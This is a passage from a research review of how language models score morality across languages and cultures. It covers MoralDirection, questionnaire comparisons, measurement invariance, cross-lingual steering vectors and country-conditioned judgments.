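High scores for poison and strangling in German do not necessarily mean that Germans approve of them. The poison score is probably high because the German word, "Gift", is spelled like the English word for a present. Similarly, Czech "vrah" (murderer) resembles the Russian word for a doctor when written in Latin letters. The researchers had no explanation for the strangling score, although many sentences with that verb scored highly. XLM-R also gave a strongly positive score to any Czech sentence containing the word for a crowbar.

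Only a multilingual model can confuse one language with another, and most of the obvious errors in Czech disappeared in the monolingual Czech model. But monolingual models make mistakes too, as the Czech score for "You poisoned us" shows. A model can also confuse two meanings within one language. The German verb "schätzen" means both "to value" and "to estimate", and XLM-R gave "Er schätzt mich" (he values me) a score of only 0.04.

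Other errors involve words that the model probably recognises but combines incorrectly. One example is "Traitors like you!", where "like you" sounds friendly. Another is "They're dying to meet you", which XLM-R scores at −0.31 although it describes eagerness. Negation causes similar errors because "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while leaving its other words in place. These errors are evidence that the direction measures word pleasantness, at least in part. Mistaking poison for a present is not evidence of this, because a model that tracked local convention perfectly would also make errors if it misread the word.

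The researchers read only the pairs with the largest gaps, so their examples show what extreme differences usually are. A real cultural difference would probably produce a smaller gap than the one between poison and a present, and could be among the thousands of pairs they did not read.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The group's most direct test of cultural difference used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey that psychologists have given to people in many countries. It is based on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and holds that people everywhere have all five but weigh them differently. In one part of the survey, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are to their moral judgements, and in another they rate how much they agree with statements.

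MoralDirection can only score how good or bad a phrase sounds, so the researchers had to adapt the questions. "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" became "Someone suffered emotionally". Anyone who cares about suffering should rate this low, so the researchers multiplied the score by −1. They also removed negations, which the models handled badly. "It can never be right to kill a human being" became "It can be right to kill a human being", again with the sign reversed.

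Statements that condemn something were also hard to score. Someone who opposes cruelty would agree that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things anyone could do, but the models tended to give such statements low scores, which indicate disagreement, because they are full of unpleasant words. After seeing this, the researchers replaced "worst" with "best" and reversed the sign of the score. They reworded eight statements in all, either in this way or by removing negations, and made the same changes in the translations. They describe this as a type of prompt engineering. It made the scores more coherent, but it also meant that the researchers' view of a sensible answer helped to shape the test.

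They then averaged the scores for each of the five concerns and compared them with survey results from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China, but had no Arabic-speaking sample. None of the models matched the human averages, or even their order. Scores differed between languages, sometimes considerably, but not in a way that cultural differences would explain. Scores were somewhat more alike across the languages in XLM-R than across the monolingual models, which the group treats as weak evidence that combining languages in one model makes their scores more similar.

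The human figures are also an imperfect standard. Most came from university settings, and the participants tended to be highly educated and left-wing. In the three Western countries, answers varied more within each country than between countries. The Chinese participants answered more like Western conservatives. A model would need to be quite precise to reproduce the small differences between the Western averages, but it should have been able to reproduce the difference between the Chinese average and the Western ones.

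Survey researchers use "catch" questions to detect inattentive participants. Two of these questions suggest that the models were far from precise enough. "Someone was good at math" should score close to zero, since it has nothing to do with morality. It did in English, Czech and Chinese, but both models gave the German version a moderately positive score, probably because the translation includes "Leistungen", which suggests achievement. "It is better to do good than to do bad" should score close to the maximum, but its scores ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive. Hämmerl and colleagues remark that the models might not have passed as serious respondents in a real survey.

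### A similar result from a different method

The mismatch with human surveys also appears without MoralDirection. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) tested three multilingual models in 13 languages without using any direction. They took questions from the World Values Survey and from the work of Geert Hofstede, a psychologist who compared national cultures along dimensions such as individualism. They turned each question into a sentence with a gap and compared how strongly the model favoured two opposite words for the gap. For example, a question about the importance of leisure could become "Leisure is …", with "important" and "unimportant" as the options.

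Arora and colleagues found that the models' answers differed from one language to another, but the differences matched the survey results only weakly. They studied values in general, many of which are not moral, and measured word choices instead of positions in the model's space. Because their result was similar despite these differences, Hämmerl and colleagues' finding is less likely to come merely from the choice of verbs or the use of PCA. However, both studies used models of the same generation and relied on translated questions.

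A comparison across 13 languages could also easily miss a moderate relationship between the models' answers and national opinion. With only 13 data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

### Whether the scores mean the same in each language

Even with accurate translations and better human samples, a scale must work the same way in two groups before researchers can compare their scores. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and it is a separate requirement. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) adopts a definition in which the relation between the items on a test and the trait they measure must not depend on which group a person belongs to. If a question means one thing in Prague and another in Cairo, people in the two cities may answer differently even if their attitudes are the same.

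For moral scores, we can write a simple version of the idea as

x = a + b·t + e

where x is the score of a phrase in some language, t is the attitude that the score is supposed to measure, and e is error. The constant a shifts all scores in that language up or down, and b determines how far they spread out. To compare scores between two languages directly, we need a and b to be the same in both.

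Suppose a is 0 in both languages, but b is 1 in English and 0.6 in Czech. If English and Czech text express exactly the same attitude to divorce, with t = −0.5, the English score will be −0.5 and the Czech score −0.3, so Czech speakers will seem more tolerant. If the scores contain no error, the correlation between the two sets will still be 1, because shifting or stretching all the scores in one language doesn't change the correlation. A high correlation between languages is therefore no evidence that a score of −0.3 means the same in each.

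MoralDirection does not remove this problem. Dividing by the largest absolute score sets the most extreme verb in each language to 1 or −1, but the zero point and the relative positions of the other verbs can still differ. Each monolingual model also has its own embedding space, so its moral direction is fitted separately, to its own set of translated verbs. The German catch question, a morally neutral statement about mathematics, may be a sign of such a difference. If it scores above zero because of its wording, German scores near zero are hard to compare with English ones.

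Errors on particular phrases are a bigger problem than a general shift in scores, because they also affect correlations. They matter most in the questionnaire, where each concern has only six statements. The two German scores for "Pures Gift" differ by 1.26 (0.65 against −0.61). Changing the score of one German statement by that much would move the average for its concern by 0.21, which a reader could easily mistake for a difference between cultures.

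Surveys of people have a similar problem. Van De Schoot and colleagues report that strict forms of invariance rarely hold, and that researchers often compare group averages anyway. They describe a study of soldiers who answered questions about post-traumatic stress before and after traumatic events in Afghanistan or Iraq. The events changed how the soldiers' answers related to their underlying symptoms, so the scores from before and after were virtually impossible to compare.

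Psychologists disagree about how well the Moral Foundations Questionnaire works across cultures. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, found support for five distinct concerns across 30 societies, but the link between individual statements and those concerns differed between Western and other societies. Atari, Haidt and colleagues have since developed a revised questionnaire, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, report that it still had no validated German version in March 2026, and they plan to test one on about 1,200 people. If a model's German scores don't match a German survey, the cause could therefore be either the model's scores or the survey.

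Researchers could calibrate the scores using phrases on which speakers of both languages agree. If "kill people", "help a friend" and some neutral phrases receive the same scores in Czech and English, a gap on divorce becomes more informative. If they don't, researchers can use these phrases to estimate how the scores are shifted and stretched, and correct for it. They would also need native speakers to check each contested phrase for misreadings like the one with "Gift".

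### What this means for the candidate explanations

The high correlations between languages show that models trained on Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese text contain a direction much like the English one, so the original finding was not peculiar to English. But every candidate explanation predicts high correlations for a list made up mainly of consensus items, so these results give no reason to prefer shared norms or moral correctness over word pleasantness.

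If moral scores follow local convention, they should move towards the speakers' own opinions when the language changes. Only the questionnaire in this study could show such a shift, and it showed none. This is evidence against the idea that a small multilingual model has an accurate set of norms for each language. It is only weak evidence against local convention having some influence, because misread words could have hidden a real difference in attitudes.

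Language is also a rough substitute for culture. People write Arabic in Morocco and Iraq, and English in Nigeria and New Zealand, and a model probably blends the views of countries that share a language. If the direction tracks the conventions of particular societies, the scores for a language would reflect some average across the societies that use it, and a sample from one country would be the wrong comparison.

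The evidence for a dominant English convention is no stronger. German and Chinese fit English more closely inside XLM-R, which supports this idea. But XLM-R had the least text for Arabic and Czech, so they should have depended most on English, and they did not move closer to it. English influence is clear only in the version trained on parallel data, which learned to imitate an English model's vectors. Uniform scores from such a model are a product of its training, not evidence that speakers of the world's languages agree about right and wrong.

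## Do newer models carry one morality or several across languages?

Newer models give different moral answers in different languages, but these differences rarely match how the speakers' own views differ. Studies of the models' activations have found directions that partly carry over between languages. This evidence somewhat favours a shared representation that models express differently in each language, although it doesn't establish that the shared part is moral.

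A generative model's answer depends on its moral associations, but also on how well it reads the language, how the prompt is worded, and the later training in which developers teach it to give acceptable answers. A model could therefore have one moral representation for all six languages and still answer differently in each. It could also have separate associations for each language, learned from what Arabic or Hindi speakers write, and give the same trained answer in all of them. As with moral scores, answers that move towards the speakers' own opinions would be the sign of separate associations.

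### Answers compared with native judgments

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Its latest version includes 2026 models such as Qwen3.5. The researchers machine-translated two English benchmarks and a Chinese one. They also used UniMoral, for which people judged dilemmas in their own language.

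On UniMoral, the models matched native judgments best in English. Their average weighted F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a model for neglecting either verdict, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On the Chinese benchmark, the models scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, and slightly higher in English than in Chinese, even though Chinese annotators had supplied the answers.

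Models with an accurate set of norms for each language should have matched Hindi speakers about as well as English speakers. But the low Hindi score looks more like a failure to do the task than a moral disagreement, because on a balanced test with two options, always choosing the same one gives a weighted F1 of 0.33 and guessing gives about 0.5. The score therefore doesn't show that the models apply English norms to Hindi dilemmas.

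The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify Qwen3.5-27B's explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, received the most weight in every language except Hindi, where duty came first. The models' choices had little connection to local values. UniMoral records how much its participants care about concerns such as harm and authority. Concern about harm did not significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages.

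To see where the reasoning might come from, Farid and colleagues searched the public training text of another model, OLMo-2-32B, for phrases that appeared in its answers. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers were part of a match, so the model was not mainly copying. Of the documents that matched English answers, 97% were in English, and 89% of those that matched Chinese answers were in Chinese. They conclude that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different texts. However, a search for Chinese phrases will mostly find Chinese pages, whatever the model learned its norms from, and they caution that a match does not show that a document caused an answer.

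### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

A model given a dilemma in Chinese may also reason in Chinese, and either the input language or the reasoning language could affect its verdict. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two effects by testing all four combinations of English and Chinese input and reasoning. In one dilemma, wealthy parents won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model's verdict went against the parents in English and in their favor in Chinese.

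The study used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Nine models completed all four combinations. The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the share of "you were in the wrong" verdicts, averaged over the models.

| Change between English and Chinese | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
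| Language of the dilemma | 3.46 | 3.34 |
| Language of the reasoning | 7.16 | 6.88 |

Li and colleagues describe this as about twice the variance, but the figures are average shifts in the share of guilty verdicts. If we instead count the individual verdicts that changed, the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning matter about equally on the Reddit dilemmas. On the Chinese dilemmas, the language of the dilemma changed more verdicts in most models.

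Both results can hold because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that translating 100 dilemmas makes nine verdicts more lenient and six harsher, for a net shift of three points. Switching the reasoning language might also change 15 verdicts, but with 11 more lenient and four harsher, for a net shift of seven. Changing the reasoning language seems to shift verdicts more consistently in one direction, and most models were more lenient when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese.

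Next, the researchers looked at what the models weighed in reaching a verdict. Five models scored each dilemma for seven considerations, such as harm, loyalty and family authority. Three of the five were also among the nine under test, so the same biases could affect both the scores and the verdicts. A regression then related the scores to the verdicts:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₇x₇

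Here P is the probability of a guilty verdict, each x is the strength of one consideration in the dilemma, and each β is the weight the model gives that consideration. The constant β₀ measures how severe the model is overall. Changing the language changed β₀ but left the order of the weights almost the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The models seem to have applied similar priorities across languages with a different threshold for blame, which fits a shared representation better than separate ones. An average over hundreds of dilemmas can hide exceptions, though, and in one example the same model appealed to equality in English and to loyalty in Chinese.

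The threshold may have moved for reasons unrelated to morality. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning was associated with more lenient judgments. Some models also kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. The instruction could also have led models to role-play, since one version told the model it was a native Chinese speaker. But asking for Chinese reasoning with English moral standards reduced the effect by only 12% to 33%, so role-play is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

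Lack of practice in a language is another possible cause. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, studied Qwen3-4B, a small model that seldom reasoned in the user's language unless it was English or Chinese. Forcing it to reason in the user's language lowered its average score on moral dilemmas in six languages by 2.17 points out of 100. After the group trained it on worked examples, it reasoned mostly in the user's language and scored higher than before.

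Lee and colleagues also trained the model in one language at a time and tested it in the others. Training in Korean improved results in Hindi by 2.1 points, and training in Hindi did the same for Korean. The two languages have similar word order. There was almost no improvement between Chinese and Korean, which they consider culturally closer than Korean and Hindi. The differences are small and come from one small model, but they suggest that much of what carried over was linguistic skill. The benchmark also tests whether a model can tell what a described character would find acceptable, so a high score depends more on careful reading than on any particular moral outlook.

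### Corruption and the rule of law in nine languages

The best evidence that models have separate moral associations in different languages comes from a study of bribery, tax evasion and similar acts. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) proposes that people who live with corrupt or unreliable institutions write more tolerantly about getting around the rules, and that models learn this tolerance from text in their language. He tested six leading models in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali, and preregistered his predictions.

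In the first study, the prompts named the problem directly, for example by asking about an informal payment to an official for a permit. None of the predictions held across 48,128 ratings. Powdthavee suspected that words associated with corruption trigger the same trained response in every language. In his second study, he therefore added 15 ambiguous versions of the situations, which left the institutional failure unstated, and compared them with 15 explicit versions and nine private dilemmas, such as deceiving a friend.

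For each situation, he measured how much the average ratings varied across the nine languages. He also tested whether two languages' ratings differed more when their countries differed more on indices of corruption, rule of law and press freedom.

| Test in the second study | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| More spread for ambiguous than explicit wording (main prediction) | d = 0.37 | 0.086 |
| More spread for ambiguous situations than private dilemmas | d = 1.11 | 0.007 |
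| Ratings under ambiguous wording follow institutional differences | r = 0.16 | 0.206 |
| The same test without Chinese (exploratory) | r = 0.52 | 0.033 |

Neither the main prediction nor the link with institutions across all nine languages was significant at the usual 5% level. The link became significant only after Powdthavee saw that Chinese did not fit and removed it. He plausibly suggests that developers' training pulls Chinese answers towards Western ones and that content moderation distorts others, but he treats the result as a hypothesis for a new study to test.

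In one registered comparison that did succeed, the link with institutions was stronger under ambiguous wording than under explicit wording (p = 0.036). But the calculation overstates the certainty because it treats the 36 language pairs as independent, although they come from only nine languages.

The differences were also small. When the wording was ambiguous, the standard deviation across languages ranged from 0.04 to 0.34 on a five-point scale. Hindi answers were the most permissive, although the Bengali-speaking community had the worst corruption score. The study gives some evidence that safety training can hide differences between languages, but only weak evidence that those differences reflect the speakers' experience.

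### Whether translation removes the moral content

Most of these comparisons rely on translated dilemmas, so poor translation could also produce different answers. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate about 50,000 Reddit and Twitter posts from English into Polish. Human annotators had already labelled the originals for concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty.

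The embeddings of the originals and translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) The high similarity is partly expected, because the embedding model, LaBSE, was designed to place translations close together. A better test is whether a classifier can still detect the moral concerns in Polish. Its accuracy, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, typically fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

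Good machine translation can therefore preserve moral content, even in slang-filled posts. This makes translation less likely to explain large differences between languages, at least well-resourced ones. But the Polish posts kept the labels given to the English originals, so Skórski's study could not show whether Polish readers would judge them the same way. It also covered only text embeddings and classifiers, not a generative model's moral direction.

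### Directions that work in another language

Researchers can test directly whether a direction carries over. They compute it from examples in one language, then use it to sort approved and disapproved texts in another. They can also use it as a steering vector, which means adding it to the model's activations while the model works and checking whether the answers change:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

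Here **h** is the original activation, **v** is the direction and α sets the strength of the push.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, ran the sorting test in 16 languages on models that are now old. They used the average difference between "positive" and "negative" texts to compute directions for seven concepts, including commonsense morality, fairness and toxicity. In models trained mainly on English, or on English and Chinese, directions from the dominant languages worked well in languages with less training text, but directions from those languages worked well in the dominant ones less often. In BLOOMZ, whose training text was more balanced across languages, directions carried over both ways.

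The group also measured how similar different languages' directions were. After allowing for the amount of training text, similarity in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was strongly related to language family (a correlation of 0.77) and grammar (0.63), but only weakly to geography (0.21). Neighbouring societies often share customs, so the link with geography might have been stronger if the model had learned separate moral associations for each language. However, these figures are averages over all seven concepts, and morality may behave differently from concepts such as toxicity or truthfulness.

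In March 2026, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* still listed as an open question whether a steering vector computed from English text works in other languages. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since tested vectors computed from Chinese text in *Same Values, Different Languages?*. Their 12 values, which include integrity, patriotism and the rule of law, match the Chinese government's list of core socialist values. A model wrote dilemmas on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*, each with one action that upholds a value and another that puts something else first, such as personal gain. After filtering, reviewers kept 14,400 dilemmas, which the group translated into five languages.

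The researchers computed a vector for each value in the same way, from the value-aligned and conflicting actions, and added it to the half of the model's layers where the two sets of actions differed most. The model then rated how closely the value-aligned action resembled its own choice. Vectors from Chinese dilemmas raised these ratings in all five other languages tested. The researchers take this as evidence of partial sharing between languages.

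The rating question includes only the value-aligned action, so a vector that made the model more agreeable about everything would also raise the ratings. The values are also not distinctively Chinese. The dilemmas set justice against nepotism and friendliness against revenge, and most societies would side with justice and friendliness. The transfer may show only that models represent approval of widely shared values similarly in several languages, not that a Chinese moral outlook carries over.

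Mistral-7B's answers without steering also count against the idea that its answers in each language reflect local convention. The model, which was trained mainly on English, endorsed these Chinese values least when asked in Chinese, with an average rating of 63.6 out of 100, compared with 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian. In one dilemma, a county governor can promote resorts that would bring growth but damage wildlife habitats. The model rated this action 0 out of 4 in Chinese, citing the habitats, and 4 in Russian, citing economic freedom. A difference between Chinese and Russian opinion seems unlikely to explain this.

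### One representation or several?

Research on how models process languages makes it plausible that they share a representation of morality across languages. Xu, Dong and colleagues found that directions from different languages were most alike in a model's middle layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that language-specific information is concentrated in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) found that the middle layers worked best for transferring knowledge between languages, and deeper layers for steering a model towards culturally local answers. A model could therefore judge an action in much the same way in Hindi and English, then express that judgment differently.

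The shared representation is not necessarily English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared two ways of identifying the language of a model's internal states. The states looked more English when translated into words from the model's vocabulary, and closer to the language of the prompt when compared with typical activations for each language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that models trained separately on single languages still have partly matching representation spaces, which researchers can line up by rotating one. So similar texts about a similar world may be enough to produce similar representations.

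Some findings fit better with separate associations for each language than with one shared set. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that adding a second language to a model's training changed how its English concepts relate to each other, and the concepts tested included individualism and collectivism. This shouldn't happen if every language contributed the same associations. Models also contain more knowledge of local cultures than their default answers reflect. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), a steering vector averaged over several cultures helped a model give locally appropriate answers for a culture left out of the average. The paper acknowledges that the vector may simply produce "the 'non-American' answer".

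Both readings can therefore be partly right. A model may use the same broad distinction between approved and disapproved actions across languages but have different associations in each language for particular topics, such as tax evasion or duties to parents. The transfer studies mostly test the broad distinction, because their translated examples keep the same labels in every language. If an American labeled a contested question, a direction that followed Korean opinion would be scored as wrong wherever the two disagreed.

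### What a successful transfer leaves open

A direction computed from good and bad examples captures everything that differs between the two groups. If the good actions are also more pleasant, the direction mixes morality with pleasantness. It can then separate good from bad actions in another language through pleasantness alone, even if the two languages share no moral representation.

Suppose the English direction is **v** = 3**m** + 4**p**, where **m** is the model's representation of morality in English and **p** its representation of pleasantness. In Korean, the same good and bad actions differ by **d** = 3**n** + 4**p**, where **n** is a separate Korean representation of morality. Assume that **m**, **n** and **p** all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Then

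**v** · **d** = 4 × 4 = 16

The result is positive, so the English direction ranks the good action above the bad one in Korean. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 16/25, or 0.64. The two directions share only pleasantness, but a researcher who saw this similarity might conclude that the model has one morality for both languages.

Pleasantness carries over between languages in at least one real model. Radwan and colleagues translated their nine emotion stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian. In mT0-base, a small multilingual model, directions from the translated stories sorted film reviews even better than the English baseline. But the same method performed no better than chance in Qwen3-4B, and the English and French directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.16. Languages may also share a representation of compliance with norms of any kind, since the components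 that Liga and colleagues linked to moral verdicts also serve other norms.

To find out what transfers, researchers would need good actions with unpleasant descriptions, and contested actions labeled by native speakers of each language. The contested actions would be useful because, as Xu, Dong and colleagues suggest, an English direction's errors on texts in another language may reveal a difference in values. If an English direction failed mainly on items that Korean and American readers judge differently, and a Korean direction classified those items correctly, that would be good evidence of separate moral associations.

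## How does a present-day model score what other societies accept, or once accepted?

When a prompt names a country, models capture only part of how its moral views differ from those of other countries. The original moral direction captures these differences poorly. Newer models do better, but researchers have mostly asked them to predict a society's opinion rather than judge an action. There is even less evidence about past societies, because nobody seems to have used a moral direction to score practices such as slavery when the prompt names a period.

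### Adding a country to the phrase

Ramezani and Xu added a country to each phrase but left MoralDirection and its English Sentence-BERT model unchanged. They compared the scores mainly with the World Values Survey, which had asked how justifiable people found 19 practices, including divorce, bribery and wife-beating. They also used a Pew Research Center survey that had asked about eight topics, such as gambling and contraception, in 40 countries, with about 100 respondents in each. Ramezani and Xu rescaled both sets of answers to run from −1 (never acceptable) to 1 (always acceptable).

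They scored GPT-2 and GPT-3 by word probabilities instead, comparing opposite endings to a beginning such as "In [Country] getting a divorce is":

score = average of log( P(approving ending) / P(disapproving ending) )

The average covers five pairs of endings, such as "right" and "wrong". GPT-3 also answered a multiple-choice question about what people in the country believe.

MoralDirection's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the judgments of the Darmstadt group's English-speaking crowd. On the survey topics, with no country named, the correlation was 0.21 with the World Values Survey and about zero (−0.04) with Pew. Naming the country did not make MoralDirection accurate, and Ramezani and Xu single out Sentence-BERT and GPT-2 as especially inaccurate. The table gives the correlations they report for the larger models.

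| Model | English norms | World Values Survey, no country | World Values Survey, country named | Pew, no country | Pew, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3, word probabilities | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3, multiple choice | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

Scores drop from the first column to the others partly because the English list is full of items that most people agree on and the surveys are not. The effect of naming the country is more informative. Naming it made almost no difference on the World Values Survey but helped all three models on Pew, where nearly every topic is contested. Some of GPT-3's gain on Pew could come from memorization, because the model could reproduce sentences from the survey's website, but its scores and its ranking of the countries differed from the published ones.

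These results also depend on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers changed the sentence to "People in [Country] believe [Topic] is …", GPT-3's correlation with the World Values Survey fell from 0.41 to 0.08, and all three GPT-2 models had negative correlations. GPT-3's correlation with the Pew survey stayed about the same, at 0.54. The new wording refers more clearly to local opinion, so a model with reliable knowledge of that opinion should have done at least as well.

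### Matching countries without telling them apart

Each of these correlations pools every combination of country and topic. A model can therefore score well in two ways: by ranking the topics correctly (theft is worse than divorce), or by ranking the countries correctly on a given topic. To separate the two, we can write a country's rating of a topic as

x = μ + d

where μ is the topic's average over all countries and d is how far this country departs from it. Suppose a model gives every country the worldwide average μ, and so has no idea that countries differ. Its correlation with the ratings is still

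r = √( variance of μ / variance of x )

If topic averages accounted for 80% of the variation (an invented figure), this model would reach 0.89.

Ramezani and Xu tried to improve GPT-2 by training it further on sentences such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable", which they built from individual survey answers. They then tested it on combinations of country and topic it had not seen.

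| Held out from training (World Values Survey) | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of country and topic | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Whole countries | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Whole topics | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The model did almost as well on new countries as on new combinations, and much worse on new topics. We would expect this pattern if training mainly taught it how people everywhere rate each topic.

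The training also weakened GPT-2's correlation with the English norms, which fell from 0.80 to between 0.70 and 0.72, and to between 0.61 and 0.67 when the researchers used Pew's answers instead. They describe this as a trade-off between cultural knowledge and English norms. It could also be a more ordinary side effect, since training a small model on thousands of near-identical sentences often makes it worse at other things.

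### Which topics the world disagrees about

Ramezani and Xu also tested whether the models' scores vary most on the topics that divide countries. For each of the 19 topics in the World Values Survey, they took the standard deviation across countries of the human ratings and of the model's scores, then correlated the two sets of standard deviations. The correlation was fairly high for MoralDirection (0.62), GPT-2 (0.58) and GPT-2 Medium (0.73). GPT-3 showed no significant correlation, and its scores varied more across countries on theft than on abortion. No model had a significant correlation on the Pew survey, but its eight topics are too few to detect much.

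MoralDirection's 0.62 is weak evidence that the direction follows local opinion, because the model's scores matched the countries' actual ratings poorly. The figure fits the local-convention account, which predicts that scores vary between countries on contested items but not on consensus items. However, a standard deviation measures only how far the scores spread, and it would be the same if the model had confused the strict countries with the lenient ones.

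In countries outside the rich West, MoralDirection rated premarital sex, homosexuality, abortion and bribe-taking as more acceptable than people there did. In rich Western countries, it rated premarital sex, divorce and euthanasia as less acceptable than people there did. Premarital sex appears in both groups, which suggests that the method understates how much strict and lenient countries differ.

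Errors about violence need another explanation. Judging by its word probabilities, GPT-3 rated political violence and wife-beating as more acceptable in non-Western countries than surveys show, and all the GPT-2 models did the same for political violence. MoralDirection did not make these errors. Ramezani and Xu suggest that English text often mentions such violence together with non-English-speaking countries, so a model may treat frequent mention as approval. Their published comparison lists only the practices rated too leniently outside the West and those rated too strictly within it, so GPT-3 may also have been too lenient about political violence in Western countries. In that case, the error would concern political violence in general rather than non-Western countries in particular.

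### Later models

Later work by a group at Utrecht University supports that suspicion, since political violence was also the hardest topic when the group averaged errors over many newer models. The group's results show how much the method matters. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) used the same surveys and nearly the same sentences as Ramezani and Xu, but found negligible and sometimes negative correlations for GPT-2.

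*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to about 20 models. GPT-4o, which gave a number directly, had correlations of 0.50 on the World Values Survey and 0.62 on Pew. Llama 2 70B, scored by word probabilities, had correlations of −0.33 and −0.60. These negative correlations probably arise because the probabilities of the endings reflect things other than opinion, such as how common a phrase is, not because the model tends to approve of what people condemn.

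*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) reported much higher correlations. Its prompt told the model to recall a country's norms, reason about whether the behaviour was acceptable in that culture, and then give a score. On the World Values Survey, Claude 3 Opus reached 0.90 and GPT-4o 0.89. Averaged over the 20 models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.75 with this prompt and 0.66 with word probabilities. A single figure for a single model deserves little trust, however, because the same model, also scored by word probabilities, had a correlation of only 0.04 in the Utrecht group's other study.

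The figure of 0.90 also pools topics and countries, so it doesn't show how well Claude 3 Opus can tell countries apart. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a more demanding measure. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours (such as flirting, talking or reading a newspaper) with one of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating. Eriksson and colleagues then correlated the estimates with the actual averages across societies, separately for each scenario, so a model couldn't score well just by knowing that one behaviour is generally rated worse than another.

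These correlations averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model. The models also made societies look too similar. The standard deviation of their estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the survey's. Prompts in the local language helped a little. None of the four models reproduced the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where respondents had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

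Most of these scenarios concern manners, such as where it is acceptable to read a newspaper, and people write less about manners than about abortion. The models did best on kissing and flirting, so they might do better on the sexual topics of the World Values Survey than these averages suggest. Still, the models underestimated differences, and MoralDirection made similar errors on premarital sex, although the models and methods have little in common.

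### The society a model assumes

If a direction tracks a dominant convention, a phrase that names no country should get the score that fits that convention. Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, the answers were closer to the model's own estimates for the United States than to those for any other society, and in the fourth the United States came second. The default is therefore a model's estimate of American opinion, and it was not especially close to what Americans said in the survey, where the United States ranked between 4th and 24th for closeness.

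A similar default appears in activations. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, gave three open models 9,261 situations based on the customs of 75 countries, such as whether an Indonesian host should open a present in front of the guest. They recorded each model's activation just before its answer, with and without the country's name. Naming the United States changed the activation least in all three models. Country names that changed the activation more also tended to improve the advice more (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). Countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey also tended to have similar activations, with modest correlations (0.28 to 0.52).

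None of this shows that naming a country changes a moral score. An activation also carries information about food, climate and politics. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could often identify which of 22 countries a cultural statement came from, with a score of 53% where chance would give 4.5%. To isolate the moral part, a researcher could project the change on the moral direction **m**:

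change in moral score = ( **h** with country − **h** without country ) · **m**

This number would be zero if a country's name changed the activation only at right angles to **m**, however large the change.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used a similar set-up. They computed directions for broad values, such as traditional versus secular, from dilemmas that mention no country. They then added these directions to the activations of models whose prompts named Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam, to try to move the models' choices towards each country's survey results. Pushing along one value also shifted the other. The same directions, or a moral direction, could be used to score the activations instead of changing them.

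### Naming a period

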